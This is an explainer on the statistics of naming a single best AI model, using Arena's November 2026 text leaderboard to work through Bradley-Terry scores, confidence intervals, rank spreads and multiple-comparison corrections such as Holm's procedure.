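# Naming a single best AI model when the top ranks are statistically tied

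## What naming a best model involves

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score, highest first. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a website that publishes leaderboards based on votes. Visitors type a request, read answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote for the answer they prefer. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard under the heading "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, which Arena described in its summary as "7 points above rank 2." Google also took second place with Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,520, and third with Gemini 4 Neon, at 1,512. Meta's Muse Wonder, in fourth place, also had 1,512. 杨 (2026) reported a Google sweep of the top three in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

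Arena's page gave no margin of error for these scores, but in a fuller version of the table from about a week earlier, Arena scored Carbon at 1526 ± 10 and Argon at 1522 ± 5. The 4-point gap was smaller than the uncertainty on either score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report, announced in its headline that Carbon had taken the top spot, but treated the two models as joint first in its text.

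Both descriptions are defensible, because calling a model "best" depends on what someone wants to measure, an estimate of it, and a rule that turns estimates into ranks. People who disagree about which model is best may be disagreeing about any of these.

### The quantity

Arena's text leaderboard measures how often people prefer a model's answers in ordinary chat. Rankings that measure something else often have a different leader. 杨 notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the AgentArena Index, which ranks models on agentic work, while Carbon was fourth and Argon eleventh. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Carbon first on its general index in October, although Carbon had the top score on only four of the index's nine tests. On the firm's index for coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 and Carbon 59.

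Averages within a single leaderboard hide the same kind of variation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that Arena's rankings change substantially with the category of prompt, and change most in mathematics and data processing.

Even after choosing a subject, an evaluator has to decide how to word the instructions, extract the answers and score them. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares 12 models under 26 reasonable configurations of the test. Four models came first in at least one configuration. Two of these results mean little, because each model led only one configuration, one by a single question and the other by three. The other two models led 16 and 8 configurations, by margins of more than a handful of questions. Calling a model "the best model on this test" can therefore be incomplete without saying how the test was run.

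### The estimate

On a hypothetical test of 400 questions, each with a right answer, model A gets 312 right (78%) and model B gets 304 right (76%).

A score here is an average over the questions that happened to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of those questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test's makers might have used. The model's true score is the share it would get right over the whole pool. The gap between the score and the true score that comes from the luck of the draw is the sampling error. Nobody can observe it for one particular test, but its typical size is easy to compute. That typical size is the standard error (SE), and for right-or-wrong questions it is

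SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For model A this gives √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points. Model B's standard error is also about 2.1 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Model A's goes from 73.9% to 82.1% and model B's from 71.8% to 80.2%. If evaluators computed many such intervals, under assumptions that held, about 95 in 100 would contain the true score. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this long-run rate and does not apply to any single interval. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that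 a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value.

Comparing A with B requires an interval for the difference between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. If the models had taken different random sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 3.0 points. The interval for A's lead would be 2 ± 5.8 points.

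When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a more precise estimate, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect which is ahead. Suppose both are right on 280 questions, A alone on 32, B alone on 24, and neither on 64. Only the 56 questions where they differ affect the gap. The standard error, which Miller computes from the question-by-question differences, falls to 1.9 points, and the interval for A's lead becomes −1.7 to +5.7. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends this paired comparison because it adds precision without more data. Here the interval still includes zero and leads for B, so it doesn't establish that A is better. If the models were equally good, luck would produce a gap of eight or more questions in either direction about 35% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, the test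 would need about 1,340 questions for the interval around a 2-point lead to exclude zero.

Real tests of this size give similar results. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the top five models answered 500 questions, and no two of them differed significantly. The probabilities corresponding to the 35% above ranged from 14% to 34%. More questions help, but not always enough to separate the models. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

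The simple formula can also make a test look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the questions are independent, and many tests ask several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Chance also enters through the models, which can answer the same question differently on different runs. Evaluators reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

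### The rule

The last step is to turn scores into ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, define a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with higher true scores. Its estimated rank is the same count using observed scores. In the invented example, A's estimated rank is 1, but its true rank may be 1 or 2.

Sorting by observed score is only one possible rule. Arena gives every model a unique place in its rank column and calls this raw ranking its best current estimate of the true one. A second column, the rank spread, shows the uncertainty by giving the best and worst places each model could hold given all the models' intervals. In the table where Carbon scored 1526, the rank column had a single leader, but the spreads of Carbon, Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder all included first place.

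Sorting models by score puts one first even when they are all equally good. If ten models all have a true score of 76% and each is tested on its own 400 questions, the highest observed score will on average be a little above 79% and the lowest near 73%. That gap of more than six points will be due entirely to luck. The leader's observed score is also probably too high, because luck helped to select it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

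In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%, which they estimate is about 0.9 points too high. They repeatedly drew new samples from the tasks and ranked the models each time. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4%. They put 13 models in the leading group.

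### Why "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean "equal"

Two models are statistically indistinguishable when the data do not settle their order. The models may be nearly the same, or one may be a good deal better but the test was too short to show it. Exact equality is the least likely explanation. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* points out that some true difference nearly always exists, and that a larger sample would very probably have revealed it. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that grouping models together means their order is unresolved, not that they perform equally.

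Showing that two models are close enough to treat as equal requires a separate test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe the usual one in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The analyst decides what difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. For models A and B, the 90% interval from the 400 questions runs from −1.1 to +5.1 points. A buyer who would ignore any difference under 2 points therefore cannot conclude either that A is better or that the two are interchangeable.

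A lead can also be statistically clear but too small to matter to the same buyer. With 40,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, a lead of half a point would have an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Neuhof and Benjamini handle this with a margin of indifference, so that a model counts as better only if it leads by more than, for instance, 2 percentage points on MMLU.

Unlike equality, being statistically indistinguishable also does not carry over from pair to pair. Suppose a third model, C, scores 71% on a separate draw of 400 questions. B's lead over C is 5 points ± 6.1, so the data do not separate B from C, just as they do not separate A from B. But A's lead over C is 7 points ± 6.0, an interval that excludes zero, so A is ahead of C. Any attempt to divide a leaderboard into separate groups of tied models will eventually face this problem.

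### Fixed tasks and choices between two answers

One of the two main ways of comparing models is to give them all the same tasks and score each result, as in the invented test. Artificial Analysis mostly uses this method. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average over nine tests, which range from 40 problems to 3,000 questions. A model's score on a fixed set of tasks has a meaning of its own, as the share of problems the model solved, and paired comparison is possible because every model took the same test. The drawback is that somebody had to pick the tasks and decide what counts as a good result.

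Arena asks people to choose between two answers to requests that users write themselves, so it needs no answer key. It converts the wins and losses into a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula. A score such as 1,527 is meaningful only in terms of its gap from other models' scores. Models also collect different numbers of votes. Argon had 20,779 votes when Carbon, a newcomer, had 4,273. With almost five times as many votes, Argon had an interval half as wide, which is about what one would expect if the width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

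These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and less well on the other. IT之家 notes alongside its weekly table that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, published in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, Souissi (2026) observed that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than on human preferences. The methods overlap somewhat, because one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, worth 15% of the total, relies partly on AI judges that compare two pieces of work and pick the better one.

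### Who acts on first place

Leaderboard operators produce the rankings and depend on public interest in them. Arena bills itself as "The Official AI Ranking" and invites visitors to vote for "the world's best AI models". An operator needs to know how much of its ranking would stay the same with a new sample of votes or tasks, and usually only the operator has the full data to find out.

AI labs announce first places when they launch models. They need to know whether a new model's lead is larger than luck would produce, and often it is not. Xu and colleagues count 13 occasions in 2025 when the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose. The median rise was 0.8 points, slightly less than the 0.9 points by which they think the current leaders' score is inflated. Journalists who report such a launch face the same question, usually with less information and time. Souissi wrote in a headline that Google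 was taking the lead and that one ranking was no longer enough. On the index in question, Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.

For someone betting on which model will be first, the true rank matters only to the extent that it helps predict the published one. A bettor needs to know which table and date the bet refers to, and what happens in a tie.

Buyers need to know how much the leading models differ on their own kind of work, and what that difference costs. A statistical tie for first may matter very little to them, since any of the leading models may do. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to the state of the art, accepts that average scores help people find good models and that picking the top scorer is reasonable for many applications. But it argues that these scores don't justify a claim of superiority. In its example, a buyer who wants a chemistry tutor picks the model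 with the best overall average and gets one that is weak at chemistry.

A regulator whose rule depends on which model is the most capable has a harder task, because overlooking the true leader could be a more serious mistake than including a model that turns out to be second. The regulator therefore needs a list of every model that the data do not rule out as the best, and some idea of how far ahead the true leader might be.

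## Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026: from votes to first place

By 22 November 2026, Arena had counted 9,241,799 votes for its text leaderboard, about 50,000 more than it had reported four days earlier. The site uses these votes to give each model a score with an interval around it, then uses the scores and intervals to rank the models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the original method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when the site had about 240,000 votes. Arena has since changed parts of the method, including how it displays ties.

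### What counts as a vote

After reading the two answers, a visitor can choose one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names affect the ranking.

Arena then discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the filters introduced or strengthened in 2025. Limiting repeats of very common prompts removed around 10% of votes. Another filter removed less than 4% by excluding prompts that try to make a model identify itself, such as "What is your name?" A third excludes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

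### The Bradley-Terry model

Ranking models by the share of comparisons they win would be simple, but as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, a raw win rate ignores the strength of the opponents. A model that mostly faced weak ones would look better than it is. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, avoids this by giving each model a single strength, written ξ. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

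P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

Equal strengths give 50%. A difference of 0.4 gives about 60%.

Nobody can observe the strengths, so Arena has to work backwards from the votes. Any proposed set of strengths implies a probability for the result of each vote. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly the votes that people cast if the proposed strengths were right. It is easier to work with its logarithm:

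log L = Σ [ H log p + (1 − H) log(1 − p) ]

The sum runs over all votes. H is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the formula's probability that the first model would win. A computer adjusts the strengths to make this sum as large as possible.

Suppose people compare each pair of three models 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 65 times. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, because under the formula the first two imply that A should beat C about 69 times. The best fit predicts 58.5 wins for A over B, 58.5 for B over C, and 66.5 for A over C. Each model's predicted total matches its actual total, which is 125 wins for A.

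On the real site, some pairs meet much more often than others. Arena's original design favoured pairs whose comparison would reduce uncertainty most, and new models start with few votes. The fit therefore gives less weight to each vote from a pair that appears often. Chiang and colleagues explain that this weighting is meant to estimate the scores the models would get if every pair met equally often.

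Arena also adds terms to the formula for things other than strength, such as the style control terms that adjust for features like the length of an answer. It added two more in May 2026, after it began counting votes from one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to. The new terms are meant to correct for both biases.

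### The 400-point scale

Strengths such as 0.34 are awkward to read, so Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000. It calls the change "purely cosmetic" and made it to put the scores in the same range as chess ratings. As in chess, the 400 goes with powers of 10 instead of powers of e:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap/400))

One unit of ξ therefore equals about 174 points. In the three-model example, A is 60 points ahead of B, and B is 60 points ahead of C.

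Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon on 22 November gives it a predicted win rate of 51.0%. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place that week gives the leader 53.7%. A 100-point lead gives 64%.

Adding 500 to every score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, so no number of votes could determine whether the leader has 1,527 points or 2,027, and the zero point has to be set by convention. In the worked example that comes with *Arena-Rank*, the software LMArena uses to compute the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124. In November 2026 the same model was 95th on the live leaderboard, among models with around 1,440 points, but the difference of about 300 points does not measure improvement.

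For the same reason, scores from different Arena leaderboards are not comparable, as IT之家 warns. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,824 for web development that week and 1,503 for text.

### Ties between answers

Chiang and colleagues mostly discuss votes that have a winner, but they let H take any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can enter the likelihood as ½, or half a win for each model.

Arena's figures from mid-November are consistent with counting each tie as half a win. Carbon had 4,273 votes in the main table and 3,309 in Arena's version without ties, so about 23% of its votes were ties. Half-wins should pull every win rate towards 50% and so bring the scores closer together. Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was 19 points with ties and 24 without. The order of the top three and the rank spreads of Carbon and Argon were the same in both versions.

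The 51% for a 7-point lead is therefore the leader's wins plus half the ties. If 23 of every 100 comparisons between Carbon and Argon were ties, Carbon would win about 39.5 and Argon about 37.5. A user who tried both on a hundred requests would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

### Standard errors

Another sample of votes would have given slightly different scores. Chiang and colleagues tried two ways of estimating how different.

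The bootstrap simulates new samples by reusing the original one. A computer draws votes at random from the real set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The computer then fits the statistical model again, repeats the procedure many times, and measures how much each score varies.

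The sandwich formula needs only one fit. For two models and n votes it is

variance = Σ(H − p)² / ( n p(1 − p) )²

The numerator measures how widely the actual results scatter around the predicted result. The denominator reflects how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. With many models, both become matrices, and the scatter matrix sits between two copies of the other, which is why the formula is called a sandwich estimator.

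The textbook formula assumes that each vote is the toss of a weighted coin, rather than measuring the scatter. Suppose A wins 50 comparisons against B, loses 30 and ties 20, which puts A 70 points ahead. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of ±70 points. The sandwich formula gives ±62, because results that include ties vary less than coin tosses do.

More importantly, the sandwich still works when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as it surely is to some extent. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single strength per AI model can't express. Chiang and colleagues rely on statistical results from 1967 and 1982 showing that, with enough votes, the estimates still follow a bell curve whose width the sandwich gives correctly. When Bradley-Terry is wrong, each score estimates the best one-number summary of an AI model's results, and the predicted win rate for a particular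 pair may be off.

Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals in large samples, but the site seems to have adopted it later. According to its changelog, Arena used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form equation of the sandwich type to save computing time. It checked that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals, and later published the code. In the code's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a variance of 10.85, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of ±6.5 points (1.96 standard errors).

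Arena also revised its weights in July 2025, giving more weight to rarely seen pairs. This makes the scores noisier, and Arena told users to expect wider intervals and more ties.

For a model that mostly faces opponents of similar strength, the interval should be roughly ±681/√n points, where n is its number of votes. This gives ±10.4 for Carbon, and Arena published ±10. It gives ±4.1 for Argon, and Arena published ±5. The weights and some lopsided pairings would be expected to make the published interval a little wider. The match also confirms that the 400 goes with powers of 10. Arena writes the formula with e in its description of the scale, but if Arena multiplied those strengths by 400, Carbon's interval would be about ±24.

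### How this differs from Elo

News reports often call Arena scores Elo ratings, and IT之家 does so throughout its weekly table. Arena did use Elo, the chess rating system, in its first version. Elo and Bradley-Terry share the same formula for the probability of a win, but Elo updates the scores after every game:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted result)

K is a fixed step size. If K is 4 points, a win between evenly matched models raises the winner's score by 2 points and lowers the loser's by 2, so Argon could erase a 7-point deficit by beating Carbon twice in a row. Recent votes count for more than old ones, so the same votes in a different order would give different scores.

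Arena notes that this kind of rating never settles, which is both a benefit and a drawback. It suits chess players, who get better and worse over time. A fixed version of a model doesn't change, so it makes sense to pool all its votes and ignore their order. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

### The top ten for 16 to 22 November

IT之家 published the following scores, intervals and vote counts. The last column applies Arena's rank-spread rule to these rounded figures.

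| Place | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 1 to 9 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 3 to 10 or lower |
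| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 3 to 10 or lower |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 3 to 10 or lower |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 3 to 10 or lower |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 3 to 10 or lower |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 3 to 10 or lower |

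Arena's own page for 22 November lists the same ten models, and no score differs by more than a point. Those small differences swap two places, with Arena putting Claude Opus 4.6 seventh and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. Neon and Muse Wonder have equal scores on that page, and 杨 attributes Neon's higher place to the models' win rates. But Arena ranks models by score alone, so the more likely reason is a difference in decimals that the page doesn't show.

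The lead had changed hands twice in the previous two months. By 杨's account, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late September with 1,509 points, Argon overtook it within days with 1,525, and Carbon took the lead on 29 October with 1,528 points, 3 more than Argon's opening score. Argon had fallen 5 points since its debut. Neon fell from 1,518 to 1,512 in its first four days on Arena's page, although Arena also relabelled Neon's setting from High to xHigh in that time. Changes of this size are normal for models with a few thousand votes, and they are as large as the gaps between the top places.

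Between mid-November and 22 November, Carbon's lead over Argon grew from 4 points to 7, even though Carbon's vote count fell by 11, presumably because a filter removed a few votes. Argon gained about 6,400 votes, and its score fell by 2 points as they came in. Carbon's score rose by 1. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can move when its past opponents do better or worse against others. Because Carbon's vote count did not grow, the extra week did not narrow its interval, which was the main source of doubt about which model was first.

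### Rank spreads

Arena defines a model's best possible place as 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible place is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are higher than its lower limit.

Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No model's interval lies entirely above that, so its best place is first. Argon's interval reaches 1525 and Neon's reaches 1522, both higher than 1517, so Carbon's worst place is third. The intervals of Carbon and Argon lie entirely above that of Claude Opus 5.5, which runs from 1500 to 1512, so its best place is third. The same is true of all five models below it in the top ten. Their worst places depend on models outside the top ten, for which IT之家 gives few intervals.

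Muse Wonder is a borderline case because its upper limit, 1517, is exactly Carbon's lower limit. The rule only counts limits that are strictly higher, so with the rounded figures Muse Wonder's best place is first and Carbon's worst place is third. With the unrounded figures, these almost certainly can't both hold. If Muse Wonder's upper limit is a fraction above Carbon's lower limit, Carbon's spread becomes 1 to 4. If it is a fraction below, Muse Wonder's best place becomes second. Arena's own page gives Muse Wonder one more point than IT之家 does, which would be enough to keep first place possible if its interval were still ±6.

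"A Google model leads" is a safer claim than "Carbon leads" because it is also true if Argon or Neon leads. In this table it is much safer. Argon could plausibly be ahead of Carbon, since most of its interval lies inside Carbon's. The Google claim would be false only if Muse Wonder were ahead of all three Google models, which is less likely because Muse Wonder's interval barely reaches Carbon's and overlaps Argon's by only 2 points.

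### Testing the rule

Arena's formula for the worst place needs to exclude the model being ranked. Every model's upper limit is higher than its own lower limit, so a literal count would include the model itself, and even a model far ahead of all the others would have a spread of 1 to 2.

The rank spreads Arena publishes show that Arena doesn't count a model among those that could rank above it. In the mid-November table, Carbon's interval started at 1516, and only two other models, Argon and Muse Wonder, had upper limits above that. Arena gave Carbon a spread of 1 to 3. Counting Carbon itself would have made it 1 to 4. In a smaller Arena table, Carbon had only 605 votes and an interval of ±25. Argon and Muse Wonder were again the only other models whose intervals overlapped Carbon's, and its spread was again 1 to 3.

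A more serious problem is Arena's statement that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the mid-November table, Argon's spread was 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 3 to 10. Both spreads included third place, so the models were tied by this definition. But Argon's score interval, 1517 to 1527, was entirely above Opus 5.5's, 1501 to 1513.

The contradiction arises because each end of a spread depends on a different ordering of the models. Argon is third only if Carbon and Muse Wonder are both ahead of it, while Opus 5.5 is third only if it is ahead of Muse Wonder and behind Argon. These conditions cannot both hold. In the table for 16 to 22 November, the definition would tie Carbon with all nine models below it, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was 26 points behind.

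Two models with overlapping score intervals always have overlapping rank spreads, so comparing spreads can only add ties that the scores don't support. A spread is better read as the range of places one model could hold. For comparing two models, their scores are a better guide, and a direct test of the difference is better still.

The spreads also guarantee less than they may seem to. A rank depends on every model's score, so a 95% guarantee for ranks requires intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing their true scores at once. Chiang and colleagues made this point, and because these simultaneous intervals are wider than intervals for individual models, they showed both. Arena's published code uses intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 95% coverage for each model separately. On a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 such intervals would miss the true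 score on average, even if everything else were correct.

### From shared ranks to unique ranks

The rank column used to be calculated differently. Chiang and colleagues defined a model's rank as 1 plus the number of models that were clearly better, meaning those whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Several models could share a rank, and every model with no clearly better rival ranked first.

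Based on the rounded figures for 16 to 22 November, the old display would have shown Carbon, Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder tied for first, followed by six Anthropic models tied for third.

Arena replaced this with the current two columns, raw rank and rank spread. LMArena (2026) lists its post on the ranking method under 14 November 2025. The scores and intervals stayed the same. Arena said that user suggestions had led to the change, and that the new display was easier to interpret and reflected uncertainty more accurately.

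Both reasons are fair. Four models in first place followed by six in third is confusing to anyone who doesn't know the formula. The old rank was also always the best place a model could hold, which favored models with few votes. In mid-November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485 points from 3,995 votes, with an interval of ±10 and a rank spread of 9 to 50. The company's older Kimi K3 had 1,487 points from 41,402 votes and a rank spread of 11 to 32. The old display would have ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro ninth and Kimi K3 eleventh, although Kimi K3 had a higher score and about ten times as many votes. The new display ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th and Kimi K3 20th, and the spreads show how much less certain Arena was about the newer model's place.

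The old display handled first place well. It named a single leader only if that model's interval did not overlap any other model's, and otherwise showed a tie. A journalist who copied the rank column would have copied the tie too. The column now shows one winner every week, however close the scores are.

The new table still contains the old ranking, because each model's old rank is the best place in its spread. Readers who see both columns lose no information, but Arena's overview page for 22 November shows only the raw ranks.

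## Methods for putting an interval on a rank

Arena works out a model's rank spread by checking which score intervals overlap. Readers often do the same by eye and treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap at all. This is too strict a test for a difference between a single pair of models.

### Why overlap is not a test

The margin of error for the difference between two scores is smaller than the sum of their margins, because both scores are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, and a z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

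These are the results for Carbon's lead over the next three models, using the figures that IT之家 published for 16 to 22 November 2026:

| Rival | Carbon's lead | Lead needed to avoid overlap | Margin for the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 7 | 15 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Neon | 14 | 19 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 16 | 16 | 11.7 | 2.7 |

The intervals of Carbon and Neon overlap by 5 points, but the difference is nominally significant. The published figures are rounded, and a change of half a point could reverse this result. The lead over Argon is not significant by either standard.

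Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the z-score for the difference between the models reaches about 2.8. Anyone who requires non-overlap before calling the models different is using an error rate of about 0.6% for that pair, when they probably intended 5%.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which isn't quite true. Arena fits all its scores together, and Carbon's score depends partly on votes against Argon. If Argon's score is too high, Carbon's tends to be too high too, so the gap is more accurate than the separate margins suggest. The correct variance for the gap is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two errors move together. Arena's table doesn't include covariances, although its published code calculates them. With votes spread over hundreds of models, the correction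 is probably small.

Ranks depend entirely on the differences between models' scores. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) argue that a valid interval for a rank has to start from intervals for these differences, and that starting from each model's own score interval is generally invalid. They also point out that ranks change in jumps, so a tiny error in a score can move a model by several places. In the November table, three Anthropic models each had 1503 points, and fractions of a point determined their order from seventh to ninth.

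### Testing every pair

Each test in a table of z values is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, and comparing Carbon with the rest of the top ten alone takes nine tests. A method for ranks has to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making at least one such mistake.

The problem is older than AI leaderboards. In 1996 Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter examined league tables of schools and hospitals and warned that uncertainty about the ranks made many of the comparisons unreliable. In 2024 Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a general method for putting intervals on ranks and applied it to social mobility across neighbourhoods and school achievement across countries. The method tests pairs for differences, corrects for the number of tests, and sets the interval for each item's rank by counting how many others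 are significantly better or worse.

A simple version uses a correction that Sture Holm published in 1979. To find Carbon's place among the top ten, an analyst would:

1. Calculate a p-value for each rival. This is the probability of a lead at least as large as Carbon's if Carbon were in fact no better.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with α/9, the next with α/8, the next with α/7, and so on, where α is the permitted error rate.
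4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. Carbon counts as better than every rival before that point.
5. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, to find rivals that are better than Carbon.

Holm's thresholds get easier to meet as the procedure goes on, but the overall error rate stays at or below α. Suppose that Carbon is no better than three of the nine rivals. When the procedure reaches the first of these three, all three are still untested, so the threshold can't be higher than α/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most three times α/3, which is α.

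For a 95% interval, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, allow an error rate of 2.5% in each direction. The first direction tests whether Carbon is better than each rival. The p-values for the six Anthropic models are all below 0.0003, and their thresholds range from 0.0028 to 0.0063, so all six comparisons pass. The comparison with Muse Wonder also passes, with a p-value of 0.0036 against a threshold of 0.0083. The comparison with Neon fails, with a p-value of 0.021 against a threshold of 0.0125, and the procedure stops there. In the other direction, no rival is shown to be better than Carbon.

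The last step is to count:

lower bound = 1 + the number of models shown to be better = 1 + 0 = 1

upper bound = the number of models − the number shown to be worse = 10 − 7 = 3

Carbon's rank interval is therefore 1 to 3. The result for Neon is no longer significant after the correction.

Including the other 417 models on the leaderboard would almost certainly not change this interval. Most of them are so far behind that their p-values fall below even the strictest thresholds, and by the time the procedure reaches the top ten, the thresholds are the same as before. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests every time, so with 426 rivals it would require a p-value below 0.00006 and widen Carbon's interval to at least 1 to 6.

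Neuhof and Benjamini also tried their method on a public dataset of about 140,000 real Arena votes. They ranked the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Their intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, including all of the top ten, and were wider for nearly all the rest. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had a rank spread of 14 to 24 and a rank interval of 11 to 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 44 points, and both methods put it alone in first place.

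The close match is partly a coincidence. Arena does not correct for the number of tests, which makes its spreads too narrow, but it also compares models by whether their intervals overlap, which makes the spreads too wide. For intervals of equal width, requiring that two intervals not overlap is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

### One model or all of them

The interval of 1 to 3 has marginal coverage, meaning that its 95% guarantee applies to one model. The interval suits someone who was interested in Carbon before seeing the results, such as a company that already uses it. Avelar Menendez and colleagues give the example of asking whether a particular model is in the top few.

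Most people who read a leaderboard pick out the top model after seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage does not support this kind of selection. If each model's interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the top model's interval is more likely than most to be wrong, because a lucky sample may have put that model first. Simultaneous coverage means a 95% chance that every interval on the leaderboard contains its model's true rank, so it holds however a reader chooses which model to look at.

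To get simultaneous coverage, an analyst puts all the tests for all the models into one Holm procedure. Ten models need 90 tests, because each of the 45 pairs is tested in both directions. With the November figures, 12 of these tests are significant, and Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder no longer is. The intervals for Carbon and Argon become 1 to 4, those for Neon and Muse Wonder 1 to 10, and those for the six Anthropic models 3 to 10.

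Covering all 427 models takes 181,902 tests, one in each direction for every pair. At most one direction of each pair can be right, so at least half of the tests can never succeed, and the thresholds stay very strict. Carbon would need a z of about 4.9 to be shown better than any given rival, but its z against the tenth-place model is only 4.7, so its interval would run from 1 to at least 10.

Mogstad and colleagues use resampling to account for the dependence between tests, which allows a less conservative threshold, but the gain can be modest. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) compared the methods on the 20 highest-scoring models from an older public leaderboard. After three quarters of the MMLU questions, resampling had established the order of 54% of the pairs that truly differed, compared with 51% for Holm's procedure.

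### Why resampling the ranks fails when models are tied

A more obvious way to get an interval for a rank is to bootstrap it, by ranking the models in each resampled dataset and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This requires no tests or corrections, but the intervals can be badly wrong when several models are equally good.

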